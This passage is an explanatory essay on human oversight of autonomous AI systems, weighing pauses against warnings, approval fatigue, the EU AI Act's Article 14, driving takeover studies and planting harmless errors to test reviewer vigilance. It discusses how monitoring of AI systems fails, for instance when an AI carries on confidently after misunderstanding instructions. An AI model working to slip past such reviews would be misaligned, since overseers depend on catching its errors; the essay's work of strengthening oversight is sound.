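Some of those 300 actions may depend on the original mistake, and the situation may have changed by the time the reviewer understands it. The plant operators Bainbridge described faced the same problem when they had to act at once. If the system pauses as soon as the reviewer raises a concern, it takes no actions during the review.

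A pause can't undo what happened before anyone noticed. If the reviewer took 20 minutes to spot the problem, the system had already taken 600 actions. The total is then:

actions after the error = 30 × (20 + 10) = 900

Pausing prevents the last 300 of these. An earlier warning could prevent most of the other 600, and limiting hard-to-reverse actions, such as payments, would make the rest less harmful.

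Requiring approval for every action also has drawbacks. The system acts every two seconds, so if a person needs ten seconds to check each action properly, the system has to run at a fifth of its speed, with someone checking continuously. People under pressure to keep up would probably start approving actions without reading them.

Even a system that pauses needs someone to notice the problem and then respond well. The chance of a successful intervention is:

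P(success) = P(notices) × P(acts well in time, having noticed)

The next table uses invented figures to show how the two parts combine.

| System | Chance of noticing | Chance of acting well in time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning, keeps running | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Warning, keeps running | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| No warning, pauses when the person notices | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Warning and pause | 95% | 80% | 76% |

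In this example, a pause alone helps about as much as a warning alone, and using both helps far more. A reviewer who notices only half the errors can prevent at most half, however skilled they are. In Austin, the first part succeeded and the second failed. Both figures also have to come from realistic conditions, because someone who expects a test error every few minutes will notice more errors than someone who has seen none for a year.

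Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, guarding against over-reliance and stopping them safely. A stop button meets only part of that duty if nobody can tell when to press it. A person who nominally approved 300 actions without time to read them could also become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

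### Is driving the worst case?

On one view, the takeover experiments are a worst case for human intervention, because drivers have unusually little time and a car can't simply stop on a motorway. Most office software can stop for an hour without hurting anyone, and its supervisor can read the records, run a test or ask a colleague, which a driver with seven seconds has no time to do.

Driverless taxis offer some support for this view. Even on public roads, engineers have found ways to let the car wait or carry on safely while a person thinks. Waymo says that in its first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas. The comparison is Waymo's own, and it covers the whole system, so it can't show how much the remote staff contributed. Still, the result suggests that a system can be safe without a person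 ready to take control immediately.

However, a pause helps only if something reliably triggers it when it is needed. Much of the research on takeovers covers cases where the car detected that it had to hand over control. An AI system that has misunderstood its instructions may detect no problem and carry on, and if its work looks finished and plausible, its supervisor has no particular reason to check it.

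The opposing view is that many AI-run processes are harder to supervise than cars. Nearly every driver can recognise a wreck in the road, but judging whether a contract omits an important clause, or whether a program has a security flaw, takes knowledge that the supervisor may never have had. If the AI does most of the work, new staff have fewer chances to learn it. The driving experiments test people who already know how to drive, so in this respect their results may overstate how well people can take over other kinds of work.

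The colonoscopy studies give this argument only limited support, since only one of the two found a loss. The missing warning is a stronger reason for concern, because even a supervisor with plenty of time needs to know that something is wrong.

The people who run a particular process could measure this directly by planting a few harmless errors in the AI's work, at long and irregular intervals. They would record how many the reviewers notice and how many of those they correct before a real error would have caused damage. Victor and colleagues did much the same using a garbage bag on a test track. Counts of approvals and interruptions are easier to collect, but they can't reveal errors that everyone missed.
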